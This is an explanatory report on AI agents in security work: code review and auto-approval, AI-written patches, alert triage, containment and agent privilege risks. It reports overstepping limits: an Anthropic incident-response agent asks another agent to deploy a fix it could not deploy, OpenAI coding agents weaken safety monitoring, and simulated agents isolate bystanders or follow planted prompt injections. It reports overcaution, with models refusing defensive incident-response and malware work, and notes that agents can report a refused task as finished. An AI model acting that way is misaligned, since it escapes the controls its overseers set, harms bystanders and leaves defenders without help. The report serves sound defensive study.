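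In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. All of those bugs had passed the original checks and reached production, so catching a third would have been a real improvement, though the rest would still have got through. The analysis doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised on harmless changes, or whether engineers would have acted on the correct warnings.

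### Automatic approval at Intercom

Intercom, which sells customer service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that agents approve just over 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. One sub-agent checks whether the change matches its description, and others look for logical errors, safety problems and known bad patterns. The system does not approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review instead. The engineer who ships a change must still watch it in production and be ready to roll it back.

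Intercom also reports that downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Clinton cites this and the 19% figure in support of automated review, but automatic approval can have contributed little to the fall. Fin's *2×*, a post on the site of Intercom's AI product, reports that the fall took place over 11 months and that automatic approval had been in use for only a few weeks. Fin credits coding agents with giving engineers more time to think about design. The 35% figure is better evidence that a company can ship much more AI-written code without more outages.

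A second comparison looks even more favourable, but it groups changes by who wrote them, not who approved them. Intercom reverted (undid after release) 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, against 5.39% of human-written ones. For the code that runs in the customer's browser, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Agents drove about 94% of pull requests and approved about 19%, so people must have approved most of the AI-written changes. The few changes that engineers still write by hand may also be unusually difficult. And a team reverts a change only when it notices a problem, so the invoice flaw, which would cause no outage, could stay in production for years.

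Counts of incident-free approvals need similar care. Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and had to revert none of them. At its later backend revert rate of 0.53%, a batch of 100 would contain no reverts about 59% of the time, so the pilot was too small to show much. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io, a marketing software company, had no production incidents after 500 AI approvals. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no incidents in 500 approvals is consistent with a true rate as high as 3/500, or 0.6%.

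A controlled comparison would randomly assign similar pull requests to human review, AI review or both. If an agent declined to approve a difficult change and passed it to a person, the result would still have to count in the agent's group. Otherwise the agent would get credit for choosing easy work. Researchers would follow the changes for months and record false alarms and the time people spent.

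Reverts are common enough to study this way. Each group would need about 4,700 changes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.5% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. Fin mentions 313 deployments in one day, so a company of Intercom's size could run the trial within a few months. Serious security flaws are rarer, so the researchers would have to plant some, count how many each group missed, and remove them before release.

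Companies already do parts of this. Anthropic's security team tries to slip malicious changes past new review agents, though Clinton does not report how often it succeeds. *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes how GitHub, a code-hosting company, tests its review agent against known issues. GitHub also tracks whether developers working on real pull requests like the agent's comments and resolve the issues before merging. Those reactions help measure false alarms, but they cannot reveal flaws the agent never commented on.

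### Agents that write fixes

When an agent repairs a known vulnerability, reviewers know which attack should stop working, an advantage they lack with most new code. In Czarniak's approach, the agent may only open a pull request. The change then goes through the usual regression tests of existing features, a rerun of the original proof of exploit to check that the attack now fails, and an engineer's design review. It can be rolled back after release.

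For the invoice flaw, the rerun would show whether a customer can still download another customer's invoice by changing the number, and the regression tests would show whether customers can still download their own. The engineer might ask whether the ownership check belongs on this page or in shared code that every page uses. Rolling back the fix would remove any new fault but also restore the vulnerability, so the team should have a temporary measure ready, such as switching off the download page.

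Czarniak recommends keeping fixes small where possible. An agent inside a developer's editor can repair one unsafe database query while the developer supervises. Broader repairs go through the pipeline, because changes across many files often break complex logic. But an agent given a single scanner warning may focus on that line and miss a larger design flaw in the same file. Czarniak also advises pinning the AI model to an exact version, since an unannounced update by the provider could alter the results.

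An agent that writes a fix should not be able to release it, either directly or through another agent. At Anthropic, an incident-response agent reads production logs when an alert arrives, works out the cause and sometimes writes the repair, but it has no permission to deploy it. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged a second Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the push. Clinton concluded that the limits on an agent have to cover its access to other agents.

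### How a wrong patch can pass

A patch can easily pass the tests without removing the flaw, as the picture-reading program described earlier shows. Suppose the program reserves 4,096 bytes of memory for a picture's caption, then copies in as many bytes as the file declares. The proof of exploit crashes the program by declaring 10,000. An agent adds a check that rejects any caption longer than 8,192 bytes. The proof of exploit no longer works, and the regression tests pass because their pictures all have short captions. But an attacker can still overrun the memory by declaring 5,000 bytes.

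A second patch might use the correct limit of 4,096 but apply it in only one place and miss the thumbnail code, which reads captions separately. A third might reject every picture with a caption. That would remove the vulnerability but stop some customers from uploading pictures, and the tests would not show this if none of the tests used a caption.

Better tests can catch these mistakes. The team could try captions of 4,096 and 4,097 bytes, run the attack through every part of the program that reads captions, and upload a variety of genuine pictures. Ideally, the agent that writes the patch would not see all of these tests, so it could not tailor the patch to them. A person still has to decide some questions. One of the PHP flaws went unrepaired for years partly because every option risked breaking other software, and no test could settle which software the maintainers should be willing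 to break.

Published measurements of AI-written patches also rely heavily on tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years. This is good evidence that models can repair many ordinary bugs, although they may have seen some of the real fixes during training. The patch with the 8,192-byte limit could also count as a success if the project's tests never included a caption of 5,000 bytes.

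Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged success, which raises the same problem of shared blind spots.

Results after release can be more convincing. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. That drop is strong evidence that the fixes worked as a whole. None of these figures shows what share of AI-written security patches are correct, and error counts are less useful for judging security patches because a vulnerability may cause no errors until someone attacks it. A security team can partly make up for this by asking a fresh tester, human or AI, to find a way around each important fix.

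### Ramp's hundred fixes

Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, says it fixed about 100 security issues in six days with "0 humans". According to the summary in *Ramp's Security Agents, How Datadog Caught Malicious OSS Contributions, Obliterating Model Refusals* (from the security newsletter tl;dr sec), a coordinating agent launched several detectors, each looking for one type of flaw. Another agent challenged the detectors' findings, which cut false positives by about 40% in a test sample.

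Ramp found it hard to reproduce flaws on a live deployment when they had complicated preconditions. For each flaw, a validating agent therefore wrote an integration test, which runs several parts of the program together. The test would pass only if the code was secure. Another agent then changed the code until the test passed. Ramp can keep running these tests to catch the same bugs if they return.

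The method depends on the validating agent knowing the correct rule. Suppose a company wants customers' accountants to be able to download invoices, but the agent writes a test that checks that only the customer named on an invoice can download it. The fixing agent will then make the code follow that rule and the test will pass, but accountants would later complain that they can't download invoices.

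The phrase "0 humans" also understates how much people did. Ramp's security engineers designed the pipeline, and the detectors' instructions included real examples of flaws from the company's code. tl;dr sec does not mention who approved the merges or whether anyone examined the fixes afterwards. The account is therefore good evidence that agents can produce tested fixes quickly, but weak evidence that a company can safely release them without review.

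TRM Labs, which investigates cryptocurrency crime, takes a more cautious approach. *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* (Jessurun and Franklin, 2026) describes an agent that triages every security alert and reviews every change to the company's infrastructure code. The agent completes work without asking a person only when the case fits a narrow set of well-understood patterns.

### What human reviewers miss

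Objections to automatic approval usually assume that human review is safer, but Intercom replies that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused one of its past outages. This shows that human review can fail, but not that AI review is better. If people approved nearly all changes at the time, the harmful changes that got through would have had human approval however good reviewers were at stopping others. Most of Intercom's largest outages came from infrastructure faults, unexpected customer behaviour and failures at other companies rather than from product code.

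Individual cases are more informative about what people overlook. Anthropic's review tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. During tests on old pull requests, Intercom's review agent flagged a one-line wording change. Staff assumed the agent was wrong until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code, so a reviewer who read only the changed line would have had no reason to object. Both companies chose these examples to support automated review, so the examples do not show how often it outperforms a person.

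People also catch some mistakes made by AI. Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, describes an AI reviewer that reported a serious timing bug in a cache, a store of recently used data. An engineer who knew the code replied that the bug could not occur because the cache held only directory names. The engineer had been asking for thorough testing of the AI-driven optimisation in that pull request and would have accepted the slower original. A simpler version eventually shipped.

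Human approval is therefore most valuable when the reviewer knows the code and has time to think about it. Intercom worries that engineers with a long queue will approve changes after only a glance, which adds little protection but leaves a record suggesting that someone checked. A company could instead let agents trace the code and run the tests, then ask a person the question that requires knowledge of the business, such as who should be able to download an invoice from the invoice page.

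Deciding which changes need such a person is hard because size is an imperfect guide. Of the changes that Intercom's agents approve, 86% are 20 lines or shorter. Small changes are easier to understand and undo, and Anthropic's tool reported problems in fewer of them (31% of pull requests under 50 lines, against 84% of those over 1,000). But 31% is still a lot, and the change that would have broken authentication was only one line long.

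A safer tier system would classify changes by what the code controls and use size only as a further limit. Even a one-line change to code that handles sign-in, payments or customer records would need a knowledgeable person's approval. So would any change to the review agents' instruction files, since a mistake there could weaken every later review.

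## Investigating alerts and containing attacks

Incident response is more urgent than code review because an intruder keeps working while the security operations centre (SOC) investigates. AI agents can shorten the investigation. Some organisations also want agents to act on what they find, which is riskier because an agent that disconnects a computer or locks an account immediately interrupts somebody's work.

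### The steps from alert to response

In the earlier example, an employee installed malware disguised as a browser update. The alert may contain little more than the names of the laptop and the file. An agent first gathers logs of the programs that ran on the laptop, the addresses it contacted and the employee's recent sign-ins. It then links events that seem related. If the file ran at 10:02, the laptop contacted an unfamiliar address at 10:03 and the employee's account opened an unusual server at 10:15, the three events are probably part of one attack. The agent should also look for a harmless explanation, such as a support technician working on the laptop that morning. It then decides whether there was an attack and, if so, proposes containment, perhaps disconnecting the laptop, disabling the account and blocking the address across the company.

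So far the agent has needed only read access. A wrong verdict may waste an analyst's time or lead the SOC to ignore a real attack. To carry out the proposal, the agent needs permission to change systems, and its mistakes then affect people who have nothing to do with the attack.

The last step is to reverse the containment if the verdict was wrong. Reconnecting a laptop or unblocking an address is simple, but wiping a machine may destroy evidence and work that wasn't backed up. Even a reversible action can have lasting effects. If a disabled account also runs overnight payments, they will be late even if the SOC restores it in the morning. The SOC should therefore record the state of a system before changing it and name someone to check the result. It can also make an isolation expire after an hour unless an analyst extends it. This limits the harm from a false alarm, but an infected laptop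 would be reconnected if no analyst reviewed it in time.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a workflow that covers only the steps that read data. A fixed query first counts the events in the network logs and lists the main addresses. A language model then selects up to four ready-made queries, may write one of its own, and searches the plain-text logs for keywords such as "failure". A second call to the model summarises the results, and a third uses only that summary to classify the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or to trigger one more round of investigation.

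The "uncertain" answer is valuable because it lets the agent pass a case to an analyst instead of guessing. Relying on a summary is a weakness because any log entry the summary omits cannot inform the final call. The models' verdicts were significantly more accurate with the workflow than without it. However, the test used logs from only one web server, covering half an hour during an attack and half an hour during a quiet period, so the result may not hold for other attacks.

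### Why most positive verdicts can be wrong

Real attacks cause only a small share of alerts, which makes even an accurate agent's verdicts hard to trust. Suppose that a SOC receives 10,000 alerts and that 10 of them come from real attacks. An agent catches 95% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts. On average it will produce:

True verdicts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False verdicts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

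Only about 9% of the alerts that the agent flags are real attacks, although it classifies 99% of all alerts correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common real attacks are among all alerts.

The agent is still very useful if it only reads. At ten minutes an alert, analysts would need about 18 hours to check the 109 flagged alerts, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000, though they would miss one real attack in 20. But if the agent disconnected a laptop after every positive verdict, it could wrongly cut off about 100 employees.

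The same agent's positive verdicts would be right much more often for a type of alert that is more often real. If one alert in ten came from an attack, about 91% of its positive verdicts would be right. This is a good reason to decide separately for each type of alert whether to allow automatic containment. A detection of known malware may justify automatic containment even if an unusual sign-in does not.

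A second check also helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose the agent checks the 109 flagged alerts against records from the laptops themselves, and confirms 95% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms. About nine real attacks and five false alarms would remain, so nearly two in three of the remaining alerts would be real. The gain would be smaller if the same misleading log entry affected both checks.

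Measured error rates can be far higher than the 1% in this example. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent they had built at Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cases derived from 129 patterns in real incidents. The agent caught 97.1% of the 475 attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. Because attacks made up 60% of the cases, about 84% of its positive verdicts were right. With the same error rates, the SOC with 10,000 alerts would get about 2,660 false positives and fewer than 10 true positives.

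That calculation is probably too pessimistic for everyday alerts, because the team designed its false alarms to look suspicious. But the 73.4% dismissal rate may be slightly too high. The paper's separate rates for four types of attack imply about 100 false alarms in total, while its overall figure implies 85. With 100, the dismissal rate would be closer to 69%.

Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced human analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, which suggests that people face the base-rate problem too. These estimates come from operational data, not the same 794 cases, so they do not prove that the agent is better.

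Better logs may improve an agent's investigations as much as a better model would. The agent dismissed only 47.8% of false alarms about malicious files. Begimher and colleagues attribute its weakness on these cases to its reliance on Amazon's log of cloud account activity. That log does not record what programs do inside a machine.

### Agents that can carry out containment

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured what agents do when they have the power to contain an attack. In the simulation, a second language model plays the attacker and follows a fixed sequence. It sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. The attack continues while the defensive agent investigates.

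The agent has 15 steps. It can investigate by searching logs and opening emails and alerts, some of which contain prompt injections. To contain an attack, it can isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. It finishes by submitting a report. Barnes scores only the containment actions the agent carries out, not those it only describes in the report.

Four models each went through 40 episodes. In the table, an action counts as checked if the agent first fetched trustworthy evidence about the machine, domain or user concerned. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

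| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, as a share of episodes with containment | Containment actions checked first | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 (100%) | 33 (82.5%) | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 (92.5%) | 26 (65%) | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 (75%) | 23 (57.5%) | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
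| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 (62.5%) | 18 (45%) | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Barnes reports that all four models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they also contained things that weren't part of the attack. For example, an agent might block the attacker's domain and then isolate an unrelated server. Across the models, there were about 0.43 wrong containment actions for every correct one.

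Barnes concludes that Sonnet 4.5 showed partly sound judgement because it investigated for longer and took a wrong action in the fewest episodes. The fourth column weakens this conclusion. Sonnet took no containment action in 15 of the 40 episodes, and when it did act, its actions were wrong about as often as DeepSeek's or Gemini's. It checked its targets only slightly more often than GPT-5.2. Much of its advantage therefore came from acting less often, which in a real company would have left some attacks running.

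The scores do not show whether that trade was worthwhile. An agent gains a point for each correct containment and loses half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap, but loses nothing for failing to contain the attack. DeepSeek earned the highest total even though it took a wrong action in 26 episodes. The penalty is the same whether the agent wrongly isolates a spare laptop or the main payment server, and the agent has no tool for undoing its mistakes.

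Prompt injections worked best when they resembled ordinary security material. These injections led to a violation in 15–25% of episodes, depending on the model, while crude commands to ignore instructions did so in at most 7%. Barnes counts a violation when the agent uses a detail that appeared only in the planted text, such as the name of a machine to isolate.

No human analysts attempted the same episodes, so nobody knows how many wrong actions a hurried analyst would have taken. The samples are also small, so Sonnet's 45% is consistent with a true rate from about 31% to 60%. The uncertainty is greater if the 40 episodes reused some scenarios, which is unclear because the paper gives the number of scenarios at this difficulty as 20 in one place and 40 in another. All the scenarios follow one common kind of attack, and newer models have since replaced all four that Barnes tested.

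OpenSec is therefore a poor guide to a current agent's error rate. It is stronger evidence that good detection does not guarantee safe containment, because these models usually found the attacker and still harmed bystanders. Barnes also found that models were more willing to act when the simulated evidence looked realistic, so a crude test may make an agent seem more cautious than it will be in production.

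### Finding everything the intruder left

Containment can also fail by doing too little. If the SOC removes the fake browser update but misses a scheduled task that downloads it again, the intruder will regain access. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including several newer than those in OpenSec, on how thoroughly they contain an attack.

The researchers attacked 10 cloud computers and saved a copy of each disk. Agents received the copy along with the alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to report what had happened and how to repair the damage. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions could trigger an alert, so an agent that investigated only the alerts would miss most of the attacker's actions. Experts wrote 280 checkpoints, and three language models graded each report against them.

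Every model was better at finding problems than at planning the repair. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.2% for detection and 58.0% for planning, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. The plans usually began correctly, for example by stopping a malicious program, but many left out later steps such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the business's service still worked. No model found every problem and planned a complete repair on any of the 10 computers.

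Agents still found far more than a traditional scanning method did. The models averaged 58.8% on detecting the mechanisms that let an intruder keep access after a restart, while the traditional method scored 2.1%. An agent's report would therefore show an analyst much that such a scan misses, but the analyst should not treat it as a complete list.

These percentages depend on the graders, three models that were also being tested. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came near the bottom, so the graders did not simply give themselves high scores. A larger limitation is that the agents only wrote plans, so the results do not show whether the repairs would have worked or how often an agent would have disrupted a healthy system while making them.

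The Amazon team looked for a related weakness, in which an agent reaches the right verdict by rewording the alert. Its agent found an average of 5.67 new facts per case, so it was doing some real investigation. The paper reports that the agent found 41.9% of the new facts that experts expected in attack cases, but this is also the figure for the best of the four attack types. Weighting all four types by their number of cases gives about 34%.

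In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models against the standard of a junior analyst. They used 135 alerts and 25 deeper investigations with 229 questions, adapted from training exercises. The original questions often gave away part of the answer, so the researchers reworded them. For example, instead of asking which address carried out a port scan, which reveals that a scan took place, they asked whether there was any evidence of one. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did significantly better than older ones, especially on harder cases, but all had much room for improvement. The tests assumed that the evidence was intact and accessible, whereas real intruders often try to destroy it by deleting logs.

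### Who should carry out the response

Many people who work in SOCs want agents to assist them without taking over. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, participants listed possible uses for language models, ranked them by impact and feasibility, and then argued against their own designs.

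They rated report writing and summaries of threat information as both useful and feasible. Most preferred assistance to full automation in triage, and a majority rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. They often complained that models lacked context about their organisation. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious without knowledge of the backup schedule.

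One analyst considered automatic response too risky, while another thought delay was the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already used a language model to automate part of the work, including triage of alerts about accounts that sign in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

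The practitioners also worried that colleagues would trust the models too much and miss real attacks. This danger differs from the false alarms that dominate SOC work today, and OpenSec's scoring would not detect it. Thurner and colleagues recorded opinions and did not test performance. Their volunteers may have been unusually interested in AI, most came from Western Europe, and those who spoke in early 2025 had used much weaker models than were available by the end of the study.

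Security companies also disagree about execution. Czarniak, writing for Mandiant, would leave containment to pre-tested playbooks so that the organisation can predict exactly what its defences will do. OpenAI has gone further. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes that AI triages almost all of the company's initial alerts before a person sees them. OpenAI is increasingly connecting these detections to bounded automatic responses, while people remain responsible for the highest-impact decisions. Brockman does not list the permitted responses or give their error rate.

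A fixed playbook is easier to test and correct than an agent, but it is only as reliable as whatever starts it. If an agent's verdict can trigger a playbook that isolates a laptop, testing the playbook thoroughly will not prevent the agent from choosing the wrong laptop. Mandiant's approach gives the most protection when a person or a fixed rule makes the final choice, but a person takes longer and a fixed rule does not cover unfamiliar attacks.

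OpenAI's approach is faster, and an agent can respond to situations that nobody wrote a playbook for. An attacker who gets in on a Saturday night may otherwise have hours before an analyst acts. The safety of this approach depends on what "bounded" means. The containment tools in OpenSec were already narrow, and the models still used them on the wrong targets. A useful bound would also restrict which targets an agent can act on and how many actions it can take. For example, a company might let an agent isolate up to five employee laptops an hour but no servers, with each isolation ending after an hour unless an analyst renews it. In the example with 10,000 alerts, such a limit would stop a burst of false verdicts from disconnecting a whole department at once.

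The two approaches can work together. An agent could choose from a short list of tested playbooks, and ordinary software could check its choice against the limits before anything runs. A person would approve anything with a larger effect. This seems the most sensible arrangement for now, because it uses the agent's ability to investigate without relying on it to limit its own actions. None of these studies measured this arrangement, so the company would still need to test it on its own alerts.

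### When a model refuses to help

An agent can also fail because its model refuses the task. AI companies train their models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, and the evidence in an incident is largely attack commands and malware. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026 when it investigated an intrusion by AI agents.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that its responders first sent the attack logs to leading models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

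Agents using GLM-5.2 analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the timeline, identified the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials from leaving the company.

The disclosure did not name the models that refused, but Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Earlier, a language model that sorts Hugging Face's alerts had linked the signals that exposed the intrusion. The safeguards therefore interfered with only part of Hugging Face's use of AI in the response.

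Refusals also occurred in SecRespond, where Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the 10 incidents, a worm that spread through software packages and stole credentials. Wang and colleagues left that incident out of the model's average, which put the model first for detection with 79.0%. Counting the incident as zero would have lowered its score to 71.1% and its rank to eighth. A company that compares models by their published averages could easily miss the refusals.

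*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals across 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers that gave only vague advice as refusals. The rate was 18.9% for incident response, 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. Current models may behave quite differently, but the variation between tasks matters because an investigation combines several of them, so an agent might read the logs and then refuse to examine the malware they point to.

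The models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with attackers who pretend to have permission. A statement of authorisation in an agent's instructions may therefore not prevent refusals.

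When an AI model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may instead fail silently and report that it has finished. The software that runs the agent should treat any investigation that meets a refusal as incomplete and call an analyst, much as Cloudflare's scanning system repeats any search that ends without findings.

### Vetted access and a fallback plan

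Removing the safeguards would help attackers as well as defenders. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that attackers have tricked models by claiming to do defensive work. It also quotes security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who argues that restrictions put legitimate defenders at a disadvantage while attackers can use capable models that lack them. Both points are sound, and Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The practical difficulty for providers is telling defenders from attackers.

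One answer is to check defenders in advance, as OpenAI does for its Daybreak programme, which has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue covers approved defensive work, including incident response and malware analysis, and gives members general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Daybreak Red adds models specialised for security and covers authorised attacks on a company's own systems, but requires separate approval and stronger identity checks. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue, but most of the usual safeguards still apply there, so a model may still refuse some evidence.

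A company without its own membership can hire an approved security firm that has one. OpenAI says the firm keeps control of the model and agrees the limits of the work with its customer. The safeguards depend on the job and can include identity checks, logging and human oversight. These safeguards matter because a criminal who stole a vetted account would face fewer refusals than an ordinary user.

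Approval for trusted access is of little use if it arrives after the attack. CNA reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the intrusion. Brockman now advises organisations to apply, and to practise on their own logs, before they need the access.

Vetted access also leaves a company dependent on one provider, which might have an outage, change its safeguards or suspend the account in the middle of an incident. Hugging Face therefore recommends that companies keep a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises responders to plan for refusals. The fallback need not be much weaker, since the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 76.3% for detection and 59.2% for planning in SecRespond, close to the results for Claude Opus 4.6. However, large open-weight models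 require expensive hardware, so a small company may prefer to arrange the fallback through an incident-response firm.

A SOC can test its plan by running the complete evidence from an old incident, including the malware and attack commands, through its usual model. It should record which steps the model refuses and repeat those steps on a fallback model. The fallback should run outside the network an attacker might take over, with its own credentials and copies of the logs. In case neither model is available, staff also need written instructions for investigating by hand and playbooks that can isolate a machine without a language model.

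## What broad access to production systems puts at risk

The broad access that a defensive agent often needs can cause harm if an outsider takes over the agent, an employee misuses it, or the agent makes a mistake.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026, sorts the risks of AI agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with cyber security agencies from the other "Five Eyes" intelligence partners: the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

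The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice would rule out letting an agent contain an attack. But the agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

### Access that exceeds the job

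An agent's privileges largely determine how much harm it can do. In the agencies' example, an organisation has an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To save time, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when the agent goes live. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices at first, because the activity looks like a trusted agent's usual work in the logs.

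Someone with limited access can misuse a trusted program or agent to do what they could not do themselves. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and it can happen inside a security operations centre (SOC). Suppose an employee may not read a colleague's email but can ask the SOC's agent to investigate suspicious messages, and the agent can read every mailbox. The employee asks it to check the colleague's inbox for phishing and summarise what it finds. Unless the agent or its software checks what the employee is allowed to see, it may hand over private messages.

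Permissions also tend to grow. A SOC might deploy an agent in January to read alerts, give it access to mailboxes in March so that it can check phishing reports, and let it disable accounts during an attack in June. Each decision is sensible, but if nobody withdraws the June permission, the agent can now both read emails from strangers and disable accounts, so a hostile email could lead it to lock out staff. Nobody approved that combination, because the company considered each request separately. The agencies call such excess access "scope creep" and warn that it can spread when one agent fully trusts another.

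### Outdated permissions and poor separation

Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up a system. One common mistake is to check a permission only when the agent starts. For example, an analyst might let an agent isolate laptops during a malware outbreak. If the software doesn't check the permission again, the agent may still be isolating laptops days after the outbreak has ended and the analyst has withdrawn permission.

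Poor separation between systems makes such mistakes worse. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a customer support agent that uses a scheduling component from another supplier. The organisation gives the component broad access without reviewing it properly. An attacker who takes over the component can use the agent's old permissions to manage customer accounts. Because nothing separates the agents, the attacker can then move on to those that handle billing and refunds.

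### The patching agent and the firewall logs

The agencies illustrate behaviour risks with an agent that installs security patches on a company's devices. Patching involves changing files, so the company gives the agent write access across the file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch to every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

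Firewall logs record connections between networks, so if the employee had been sending customer data to an outside address, the logs might have been the best evidence of where it went. The patch would have installed correctly, and anyone who checked only the patch would have had no reason to look further.

The agent accepted an instruction about the logs from someone with no authority over them. It also had permission to delete the logs, which it did not need for installing patches. A better model might have questioned this request but still accepted a more plausible one. Without that permission, the agent could not have deleted the logs, however the request was worded.

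This is also a case of excessive privilege and a confused deputy, so the five categories overlap. They work better as a checklist before deployment than as a way to classify incidents afterwards.

Agents can also behave badly without anyone trying to misuse them. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, a SOC's triage agent might close real alerts if it were judged by how few remained open. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work, and that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

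### Errors that spread between agents

Structural risks arise when agents depend on one another. In a security operations centre, a triage agent might wrongly conclude that a server is infected. A second agent might accept this as fact and isolate the server, and a third might then write a report that describes the infection as confirmed.

Small error rates add up in such a chain. Suppose five agents handle each alert in turn, each introduces an error in 2% of cases independently of the others, and none corrects an earlier mistake. The share of alerts with at least one error would be:

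1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

That is nearly one alert in ten. An agent could catch some of these errors by checking the original evidence instead of the previous agent's summary, but it would need access to that evidence, which increases the privilege risk.

Agents can also overload the systems they run on. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe agents that keep revising their plans and passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. A SOC might face this during a large attack, when many alerts arrive at once and the SOC most needs its agents.

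### Tracing a decision afterwards

Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out why an agent acted. Suppose an agent disables the finance director's account overnight, and the log shows only which agent did it and when. The SOC also needs to know which email or log entry led to the decision, which other agents contributed and whose permissions they used. Without those records, staff can restore the account but may not be able to stop the agent from disabling it again.

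Recording everything does not fully solve this. The agencies point out that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes the important entries hard to find. Rerunning the same request may not help either, since an agent can act differently each time.

### Why defensive agents are exposed to prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, as Nakibly and Babo explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026).

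A defensive agent has to read attackers' emails, their code and the traces they leave in logs, so it cannot avoid most of this risk by reading only pages the company wrote, the way an agent that answers staff questions about holiday policy can. Attackers can also influence when the agent reads this material, because anything that sets off an alert is likely to reach it.

An attacker might want the agent to close an alert about a real break-in. The attacker might also want it to lock healthy accounts or isolate working servers, so that the company's own defences cause an outage. The attacker would not need access to those servers, only influence over an agent that has it. In the OpenSec simulation, some models did choose targets that appeared only in planted text.

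The risk extends to code review. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested automated workflows from four AI providers and found that every provider was susceptible to at least one high-severity attack in the configurations they tried.

### Hidden text on GitHub

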